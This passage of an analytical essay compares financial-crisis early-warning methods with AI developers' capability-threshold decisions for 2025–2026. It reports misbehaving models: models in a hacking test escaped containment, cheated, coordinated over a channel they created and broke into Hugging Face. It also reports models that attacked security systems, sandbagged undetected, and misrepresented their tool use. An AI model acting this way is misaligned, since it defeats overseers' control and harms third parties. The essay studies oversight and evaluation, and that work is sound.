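Berg and Pattillo then tested whether this index would have predicted the Asian crisis of 1997. They estimated everything from data up to April 1995 and made monthly forecasts for the 23 countries for the next 20 months, 460 in all.

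| Alarm raised when the probability of a crisis exceeds | Correct alarms | False alarms | Missed months | Correct clearances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 31 | 52 | 91 | 286 |
| 50% | 5 | 1 | 117 | 337 |

At the 25% cut-off, the index caught 25% of the months that preceded a crisis, and 37% of its alarms were right, which is better than guessing because a crisis followed only 27% of all months. At the 50% cut-off, nearly every alarm was right, but the index missed 96% of the months before a crisis. Throughout 1996, it put the risk below 17% in Thailand and Indonesia, which both had severe crises the next year.

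The index got 69% of months right at the 25% cut-off, while a forecaster who never raised an alarm would have got 73% right. Raising the alarm every month would have been better than using the index at that cut-off if a missed month were more than about three times as bad as a false alarm.

Adding two more indicators increased sensitivity to 32% and the share of correct alarms to 40%. Berg and Pattillo also used the same data and definition of a crisis to fit a probit regression, which estimates the probability of a crisis from all the indicators together. It generally gave better forecasts. They found little evidence that crossing a particular cut-off matters much in itself. Edison, in *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work?*, found that an extended version of the signals method anticipated some of the crises of 1997 and 1998 but had several weaknesses.

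### Putting a preference into the cut-off

The cut-off with the lowest ratio of false to correct signals isn't always the best. Suppose a lenient cut-off catches 80% of crises with a false-alarm rate of 30%, while a strict one catches 10% with a false-alarm rate of 2%. The signals method would choose the strict cut-off because its ratio is lower (0.2 compared with 0.375), and would miss 90% of crises.

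Alessi and Detken (2011), in *Quasi real time early warning indicators for costly asset price boom/bust cycles*, instead start from how much a policymaker minds each error. They tested indicators of damaging booms in asset prices in 18 countries. The policymaker chooses a number µ between 0 and 1, and the loss is

*L* = µ × miss rate + (1 − µ) × false-alarm rate

A policymaker who never raises an alarm loses µ, and one who always does loses 1 − µ. Without a warning system, the best policy therefore loses whichever of these is smaller. An indicator is useful only if it does better, which gives the measure

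relative usefulness = 1 − *L* / min(µ, 1 − µ)

A perfect indicator scores 1, and a negative score means the policymaker should ignore the indicator. The best cut-off is the one with the highest usefulness. The table applies the formula to the two invented cut-offs.

| | Lenient cut-off | Strict cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of false to correct signals | 0.375 | 0.2 |
| Usefulness if µ = 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
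| Usefulness if µ = 0.2 | −0.40 | 0.02 |

A policymaker with µ at 0.5 should choose the lenient cut-off, and one who minds false alarms much more should choose the strict one or not use the indicator at all.

At a base rate of 10%, setting µ to 0.5 makes each missed crisis count as 9 times as bad as each false alarm, because the formula weighs error rates and the miss rate applies to far fewer cases. To treat a miss as 20 times as bad, the policymaker would need a µ of 0.69. An AI developer that used this formula would also have to state its base rate, or nobody could tell how it was weighing the two errors.

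### Close fits that failed on new data

A statistical model can fit past cases closely and still predict new ones badly, which is called overfitting. Berg and Pattillo found an example in a model that Sachs, Tornell and Velasco had built to explain why the Mexican crisis of 1994 hit some countries harder than others. The model had seven estimated coefficients, was fitted to only 20 countries, and explained 69% of the variation. When applied to 1997, even its most successful variant explained only 5% of the variation in how countries ranked, while the index built from separate signals explained 28%.

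Beutel, List and von Schweinitz (2018) ran a larger test in *An evaluation of early warning models for systemic banking crises*. Their data cover 22 banking crises in 15 advanced economies between 1970 and 2016. They used ten indicators, including credit, house prices and the current account balance, to predict whether a crisis would begin 5 to 12 quarters later, which leaves regulators time to act.

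They compared four machine-learning methods with logistic regression, which adds up the weighted indicators and converts the total into a probability. One test used the same data to fit and to evaluate each method. The other moved forward one quarter at a time from 2005 and used only the data available at each quarter. The table gives relative usefulness with µ at 0.5.

| Method | Tested on the data used to fit it | Tested on later data |
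|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| Single decision tree | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| Nearest neighbours (the most similar past cases) | 0.96 | −0.06 |
| Random forest | 0.99 | −0.003 |
| Support vector machine (a flexible boundary between groups) | 0.93 | −0.19 |

Anyone who saw only the first column would have chosen the random forest, which turned out to be no better than ignoring the data. Its near-perfect fit should have been a warning, because some crises depend on events that no indicator captures, and even a forecaster who knew every true probability would make mistakes. Beutel and colleagues give the example of a world in which the true probability of a crisis is 80% in half of cases and 20% in the other half. A forecaster who knew those probabilities exactly would achieve a usefulness of only 0.6.

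Whether combining indicators helped depended on the method. Beutel and colleagues also ran each method on three smaller groups of indicators.

| Indicators | Logistic regression, later data | Random forest, later data |
|---|---|---|
| Credit and asset prices | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| General economy | −0.24 | −0.27 |
| Foreign trade, exchange rate and oil price | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| All ten | 0.61 | −0.003 |

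With logistic regression, all ten indicators together did better than any one group of indicators. With the random forest, they did worse than two of the three groups, because the extra indicators let the model fit more chance patterns in the past data.

Other researchers have found that machine learning predicts crises better. Beutel and colleagues reply that some of those studies used cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back part of the data for testing. When neighbouring quarters and countries resemble each other, the held-back data is not really new to the model. Holopainen and Sarlin tested on later data and still favoured machine learning, but more than 95% of their pre-crisis periods came after the test's starting date, so the methods had very few to learn from at first.

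The test by Beutel and colleagues is also limited, because its 60 pre-crisis quarters cover only about eight crises, most of them part of the global collapse of 2007 and 2008. Beutel and colleagues don't claim that logistic regression would perform best on other, larger data sets.

The amount of data may also explain why decision trees did well for sepsis and badly for banking crises. Each of the four health systems recorded between 1,345 and 2,326 sepsis cases during the study alone, whereas Beutel and colleagues had data on 22 crises over 45 years.

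### Rare events and uncertain signals

On the data from 2005 onward, the logistic regression missed 25% of pre-crisis quarters and had a false-alarm rate of 15%. Of its 80 alarms, 45 (56%) were right. Over the whole period from 1970, only 29% of its alarms were right. Its error rates were slightly worse over the whole period, but the main reason was that only about 10% of quarters were pre-crisis, compared with 20% from 2005. If the error rates from 2005 onward had applied to the whole period, about 35% of alarms would have been right.

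The best cut-off also changed with the period. It was a probability of 8% when Beutel and colleagues fitted the regression to data from before mid-2005, and 39% when they fitted it to the later years, in which crises were more common. When they applied the model fitted to the later years to the earlier period, only 12% of its alarms were right.

Beutel and colleagues also tried acting only when the estimated probability was clearly above or below the cut-off, allowing for statistical uncertainty. The share of alarms that were correct rose from 56% to 87% (33 of 38), but 54% of quarters were left undecided, including 21 of the 60 that preceded a crisis. They suggest that regulators investigate the undecided quarters further, so the higher accuracy depends on a good second investigation.

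### How far this applies to AI

AI developers have even fewer cases than economists, perhaps a few dozen frontier models, many of them closely related. Their sample is closer in size to the 20 countries that Sachs and colleagues studied than to a hospital's thousands of patients. If a developer fitted weights to so few cases, the formula would probably explain past decisions well and fail on the next model. A points score with weights set by judgment, as in an early warning score, avoids this overfitting, but nobody would know its error rates.

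AI also changes faster than the human body's response to infection, which stays much the same from year to year. Each new frontier model tends to be more capable than every earlier one, so a statistical model would have to predict beyond the range of its data, where flexible methods are especially unreliable. Economists face a milder form of this problem. Berg and Pattillo warn that a formula fitted to countries with controls on the movement of money may fail once those controls are gone.

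Unlike patients, who don't change their pulse to avoid an alarm, governments can react to a warning. Berg and Pattillo note that a successful warning system might stop working after publication. Similarly, an AI model may recognise a test, and its developer may train it on the benchmarks in the formula. Past accuracy would then be a poor guide to future accuracy, even with plenty of data.

Researchers in medicine and finance don't fully agree on how to define outcomes either. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) examines how the second version of Epic's model performs when the definition of sepsis changes. Beutel and colleagues varied their data, crisis definition and weighting of errors, and found that switching to another list of banking crises changed the results most. One of the currency models that Berg and Pattillo tested used yearly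 data, and by its definition no country had a crisis in 1997, because the Asian currencies fell too late in the year. But researchers in these fields can apply each definition to the same records and see how much the error rates change. AI developers can't do this for weapons thresholds until they have a definition that evaluators can apply consistently to past models.

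## Deciding in doubt and checking the decision afterwards

Test results often leave a developer unsure whether its model has crossed a capability threshold, but it still has to decide about safeguards. The developer may conclude that the model has crossed the threshold, that it has not, or that the developer cannot rule out a crossing.

### What "cannot rule out" implies

Companies have treated doubt about whether a model has reached a threshold as an alarm. In 2025, Anthropic's policy required stronger protections if a model reached a threshold or if the company had not yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below it. In August 2026, OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra before deciding whether the model was past the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

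How much weight this rule gives to misses depends on how improbable a crossing must be to count as ruled out. By the earlier rule for weighing misses against false alarms, a 5% limit treats a miss as 19 times as bad as a false alarm, while a 20% limit treats it as 4 times as bad. Neither company stated a limit when it announced these decisions.

The table shows the results of applying the rule to the two-curve model, in which 10 of 100 AI models are past the threshold. The developer rules out a crossing if the probability of one is below 5% and declares a crossing if the probability is above 95%.

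| Finding | Weaker test (separation 1.5) | Better test (separation 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Ruled out | 55 models, 1 of them past the threshold | 81 models, 0.4 of them past the threshold |
| Cannot be ruled out | 45 models, 9 of them past the threshold | 15 models, 5 of them past the threshold |
| Crossed | fewer than 0.1 | 4 models, nearly all past the threshold |

With the weaker test, almost every alarm is a "cannot rule out", and four in five of those alarms are false. But a developer that waited for a finding of "crossed" would miss more than 99% of the dangerous models with the weaker test and 58% with the better one. Applying safeguards in cases of doubt also gives developers a reason to improve their tests, because better tests leave fewer models in doubt. If safeguards required proof of danger, nearly every model would pass a poor test.

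The phrase means little without a number. A company could apply it strictly when a model's safeguards are ready and loosely when strictness would delay a release.

### Two biological alarms in 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger protections than it had used for any earlier model. It had judged that the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need them, but expected that a later model might and had begun preparing. Anthropic said it could no longer rule out that need for Opus 4, because the model did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on key tests.

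Anthropic still released Opus 4 after the alarm, but with added protections. Classifiers now screened messages and answers for weapons-related content, which took a moderate amount of extra computing and sometimes blocked legitimate questions. Anthropic also used more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights from theft, including limits on how fast data can leave its secure systems. It said it might remove or relax the protections if it later concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

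Later evidence has not settled whether the alarm was right. Anthropic still applies protections of this kind to newer models, but this reflects continuing doubt and doesn't show that Opus 4 was dangerous. The laboratory trial of models from mid-2025, though large, was too small to distinguish a harmful effect from no effect.

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a web browser and other software. It designated the system High for biological and chemical capabilities as a precaution. In June, OpenAI had announced that its models were approaching that level and described the safeguards and extra testing it planned.

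Fourteen months later, OpenAI was still using the High level as a precaution. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports four tests of practical laboratory knowledge, each with a cut-off based on human expert performance. For the first, the Virology Capabilities Test, OpenAI sets the cut-off at the score of an expert at about the 80th percentile, while Anthropic uses the expert average.

| Test | Cut-off | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as successes |
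|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Unwritten laboratory knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI uses the last column, which gives an upper bound on what the model would score if it answered everything. Astra exceeded three of the four cut-offs by that measure, but only two by its unadjusted scores. The adjustment matters on the third test, where Astra answered 38 of 60 questions correctly and refused, or only partly answered, about 16. If it had got those 16 right as often as the others, it would have scored 86%, still above the cut-off.

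The table justifies an alarm under the rule but doesn't prove that Astra can help a novice make a weapon. OpenAI says that two of the four tests may be saturated and that further laboratory trials could change its conclusion. We therefore still don't know whether the original High designation was right.

OpenAI ruled out Critical biological capability for Astra. It used four tests of biological prediction and design, three of them new, and Astra scored below the cut-off on all four. The closest result was 0.53 against a cut-off of 0.60. But OpenAI calls its cut-offs preliminary. It says that cut-offs for the three new tests are difficult to set, and that it relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. If the cut-offs are too high, the decision to rule out Critical capability could be a missed alarm.

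### Cybersecurity alarms in 2026

OpenAI first treated a model as High for cybersecurity in February 2026, again as a precaution, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI protects such models by training them to refuse harmful requests, running classifiers, and looking for abuse afterwards, and it has strengthened these safeguards with each release. By August, it had also rated GPT-5.6 Sol High, and in September it rated Astra Critical. These later ratings suggest that the February alarm came at a reasonable time, but because they concern the model's successors, they don't show whether GPT-5.3-Codex itself had reached High.

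The Astra decision is better documented. On the evening of 6 August, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical capability. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and monitored every use of the model as an agent. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* stressed that the assessment was preliminary and that OpenAI had not yet classified the model as Critical.

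It did so on 1 September. Astra had scored 100% on a public benchmark of exploiting known software flaws, but OpenAI worried that the answers might have been in the training data, so it built a private version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate assessments led by experts, it broke through the protections of a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

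One of the two definitions of Critical requires success against "many" hardened critical systems, but OpenAI's published examples cover only a few, so the company still had to judge how far the results would generalise. Given how serious a miss could be, the results were a reasonable basis for an alarm.

An outside test also found a large increase in ability. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 difficult challenges based on real systems (38%), compared with 34 (15%) for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular worked with OpenAI on the evaluation, and a 38% success rate doesn't by itself show that a model has crossed the Critical threshold. But this alarm has much better support than the biological ones, mainly because testers can check whether an attack works.

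The effects of the Astra alarm on OpenAI and its users are hard to isolate. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release, but it had paused some training for two weeks because of the Hugging Face break-in, not the August finding. It restarted a large training run for future versions on 28 August. At release, it limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers and warned other users that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate tasks, including long ones unrelated to cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that monitoring the model for unauthorised actions has a "significant compute cost". OpenAI didn't quantify any of these effects, so outsiders can't compare them with the harm the alarm might prevent.

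### One company, two findings on weapons

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. Its *System Card* (2026) treats the model as having reached the first of the company's two chemical and biological thresholds, for help with known weapons, but not the second, for help with novel ones. Anthropic reasoned that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1, which it had already judged to be below the second threshold, and that Opus 5.5 still had several of the weaknesses behind that judgment. These weaknesses limit how far the model can substitute for scarce experts.

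Comparing a model with one already cleared saves a lot of testing and provides good evidence, provided the earlier clearance was right. If it was wrong, the new one probably is too. Small differences also accumulate. If each of seven models were 10% more capable than the one before, the last would be nearly twice as capable as the model the company first cleared, although no single step looked important. Google DeepMind guards against this accumulation by comparing each model with the last one it fully assessed.

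Opus 5.5 has the same expanded biological safeguards as two earlier models, so the first finding probably added little burden. In cybersecurity, Anthropic temporarily widened its safety margin against attempts to bypass its safeguards while it works to reduce false positives from its classifiers. The wider margin burdens users with legitimate requests. No later evidence has shown whether either weapons finding was right.

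The decisions of November 2026 do not settle these questions either. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber a Critical rating and GPT-6.2 Astra a High rating for biology, while Anthropic declared its automated-research threshold met because of models it expected to build. Anthropic's finding is a forecast, so outsiders could check it if Anthropic said when it expected to cross the threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists the tests used to assess each level separately from "additional informational assessments", so readers can see which results were meant to affect the decision.

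### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, models in an internal OpenAI test of hacking ability escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Astra was not involved. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes OpenAI's preliminary account, in which the models obtained information that helped them cheat on the test.

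Containment failed. Based on later tests, OpenAI believes the safeguards it was using for released models when the break-in happened would have prevented it. If so, the company already had adequate protection but had not applied it to the internal test.

It is less clear whether OpenAI had also missed a capability alarm. It had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High for cybersecurity, and it repeated that assessment in August, after the break-in. One definition of Critical is the ability to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. The break-in looks similar, because the models found their own way into another company's systems using a previously unknown flaw.

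However, one break-in does not show that a model could do the same to other well-protected targets, and it is debatable whether the systems involved were hardened in OpenAI's sense. The agents also shared information through a communication channel they had created. Tests that run one agent at a time could measure each agent correctly and still miss the danger by underestimating what a group can do.

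OpenAI's framework requires safeguards before deployment for a model rated High, and also during development for a model rated Critical. If the models in the July test were past Critical, a missed alarm led OpenAI to omit safeguards its own rules required. If they were only at High, the threshold for requiring safeguards during development was too high, because models below it could already harm another company.

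A different kind of warning had come earlier. Weeks before the break-in, according to a timeline cited by CSIS, models in training that had accidentally received impossible tasks used shared infrastructure to coordinate and cheat. OpenAI discovered this after it caused an outage, fixed the immediate flaws and resumed training. Within days, agents had recreated the channel they later used in the break-in. This behaviour showed what the models tended to do, which a threshold based only on ability does not measure.

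OpenAI later tested for that tendency by giving models very hard tasks and the opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems instead. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56% of runs, while Astra, the more capable hacker, never did. A developer therefore needs separate alarms for what a model can do and what it tends to do. OpenAI cautions that passing such tests does not show that a model will behave reliably elsewhere.

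The break-in was thus a containment failure, made worse by an inadequate response to a warning about the models' behaviour. It was plausibly also a missed capability alarm, but this is unproven.

### Why a quiet year proves little

Once a developer has responded to an alarm, its safeguards may prevent the harm that would have shown the alarm was right. Suppose that without safeguards, a flagged model would lead to four detectable attacks a year on average if it is past the threshold and one if it is not, and that the developer considers the two cases equally likely. After a year without an attack, the probability that the model is past the threshold would fall from 50% to about 5%. If safeguards stop 95% of attacks, it would fall only to 46%.

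Safeguards can also interfere with later tests, as Astra's refusals did, so a developer has to keep and carefully protect a version of the model that does not refuse.

Cleared models present the opposite problem, because their developers have less reason to keep investigating them. Take the earlier example of 100 models, in which the test correctly flags 8 of the 10 models past the threshold, misses 2 and raises 9 false alarms. Suppose later investigators thoroughly retest all 17 flagged models but only a tenth of the 83 cleared ones. On average, they will confirm all 8 correct alarms and find 0.2 of the 2 misses. Someone who counted only these findings would estimate the test's sensitivity at 98%, although it is 80%. The investigators would also have an 81% chance of finding neither missed model.

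If investigators retest a random tenth of the cleared models, they can estimate the total number of misses by counting each one they find as ten. With so few frontier models, the estimate would still be very uncertain, so it would be better to retest every cleared model that was close to a threshold.

GPT-6 Astra is a good candidate for such a retest. OpenAI found that it was below the High level for AI self-improvement, but also that it can underperform undetected when testers instruct it to. *AI #194* (Mowshowitz, November 2026) mentions a finding that Astra underperforms on safety research tasks. If it also did so on the research tests used to clear it, its scores understated its abilities. Neither finding shows that this happened, but a retest by outsiders who could fine-tune the model would provide better evidence than the original scores alone.

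Outside scrutiny of a cleared model has some precedent. Anthropic (2025) asked METR to review its report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4, although the company had found the model below its automated-research threshold. The review was a useful trial run for future models, but it examined the company's argument about risk rather than independently retesting the model's ability.

### Predictions that OpenAI checked after release

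OpenAI has also checked its predictions for a different problem, the everyday misbehaviour of chatbots. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tests a method called deployment simulation. The researchers took real conversations with an older model, cut them off after one of the user's messages, and had the new model write the next reply. A language model then checked these replies for misbehaviour, and the rate it found was the prediction. After release, the same checker examined the new model's real replies.

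The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. It covered 20 categories of misbehaviour, from sexual content to deceiving users about which tools the model had used. For the nine categories of prohibited content, Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's standard tests, which use difficult prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. They also compared the simulation with a forecast that nothing would change.

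| What the researchers compared | Deployment simulation | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of changes of at least 1.5 times, prohibited content | 12 of 13 right (92%) | Standard tests: 7 of 13 (54%) |
| Direction of all changes, prohibited content | 20 of 27 right (74%) | Standard tests: 16 of 27 (59%) |
| Closer estimate of GPT-5.4's rate, prohibited content | 6 of 9 categories | Standard tests: 3 of 9 |
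| Better forecast of GPT-5.4's rate, all categories | 11 of 20 categories | No change: 9 of 20 |

The difference between 92% and 54% is encouraging, but it comes from only five cases in which the methods disagreed, and the simulation was right in all five. If the methods were equally good and the cases independent, that would happen by chance one time in 32. But three of the five cases concern extremism, for which the standard tests found no failures in any model and so predicted no change. Without the extremism cases, the simulation would be right in 9 of 10 cases and the standard tests in 7 of 10.

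The simulation predicted the size of changes less well. For GPT-5.4, it scored no better on average across all 20 categories than a forecast of no change, although it did better in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Its worst prediction was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had done a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. With a cut-off of 10 per 100,000, this would have been a missed alarm.

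The researchers could investigate the cause of the error because they had a real rate to compare with. They had GPT-5.4 reply again to conversations from its own release, and the simulated setting still gave a different rate from real use. The main problem was therefore the simulation, not a change in what users asked. They estimate that if the simulation had matched real use perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

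Williams and colleagues also registered their forecasts publicly, filing the first set on 6 March 2026, before releasing GPT-5.4, and a revised set on 20 April, after the release but before they had looked at the results. They later corrected two mistakes that had both favoured their method. The probability that chance alone would produce such an advantage over the standard tests was 13% with the original forecasts, 0.6% with the revised ones and 4.7% after the corrections. They say the final figure should not count as confirmation. Without the public record, readers would have seen only the last result and might have trusted it more.

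Outsiders could use a version of the method with public data. Predictions based on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for predictions based on OpenAI's recent private data. WildChat consists of conversations with older OpenAI models, so it may work less well for other companies' models.

Deployment simulation doesn't measure whether a model has a rare and catastrophic ability. Something that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million, and a 95% chance of seeing it at least once would require about 30 million. Old conversations may also contain no requests that would reveal a new model's abilities, because users had no reason to make them of the weaker model. The study also excluded business customers and programmers using OpenAI's coding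 tools. The study's lesson for capability thresholds is to make a precise prediction and later measure the outcome in the same way, but the outcome should be something other than harm in ordinary use.

### Keeping a record that others can test

For a capability threshold, that outcome can be a later, more thorough test. CSIS recommends recurring independent evaluations, with a new assessment whenever a model's performance changes materially. In the Carnegie report on California's law, Ziosi and co-authors describe a similar division of work, in which companies assess their own risks and government bodies can verify their claims. A developer could make its decisions checkable in four steps:

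1. Before testing, record the cut-off, the probability that counts as "ruled out", and what each finding will trigger.
2. Before release, record the estimated probability that the model is past the threshold, along with the evidence for it.
3. Say what later evidence would change that estimate, who will look for it and by what date.
4. Give outside testers a version of the model that doesn't refuse, and have them retest cleared models as well as flagged ones with the same tools and effort.

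Suppose the developer estimates a 15% probability that its model is past the threshold and raises an alarm at anything above 5%. It adds safeguards and predicts that a better test six months later will reveal the ability in 90% of models that have it, and in no others. If outsiders run that test and find the ability, the alarm was correct. If they find nothing, the probability falls to 1.7% and the developer can reasonably relax the safeguards.

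The same retest can check clearances. If companies cleared 20 models, each with an estimated 3% probability of being past a threshold, outsiders should find the ability in about one model at most. If the estimates were right, the chance of finding it in three or more would be only about 2%, so that result would mean the companies had probably been clearing models too easily.
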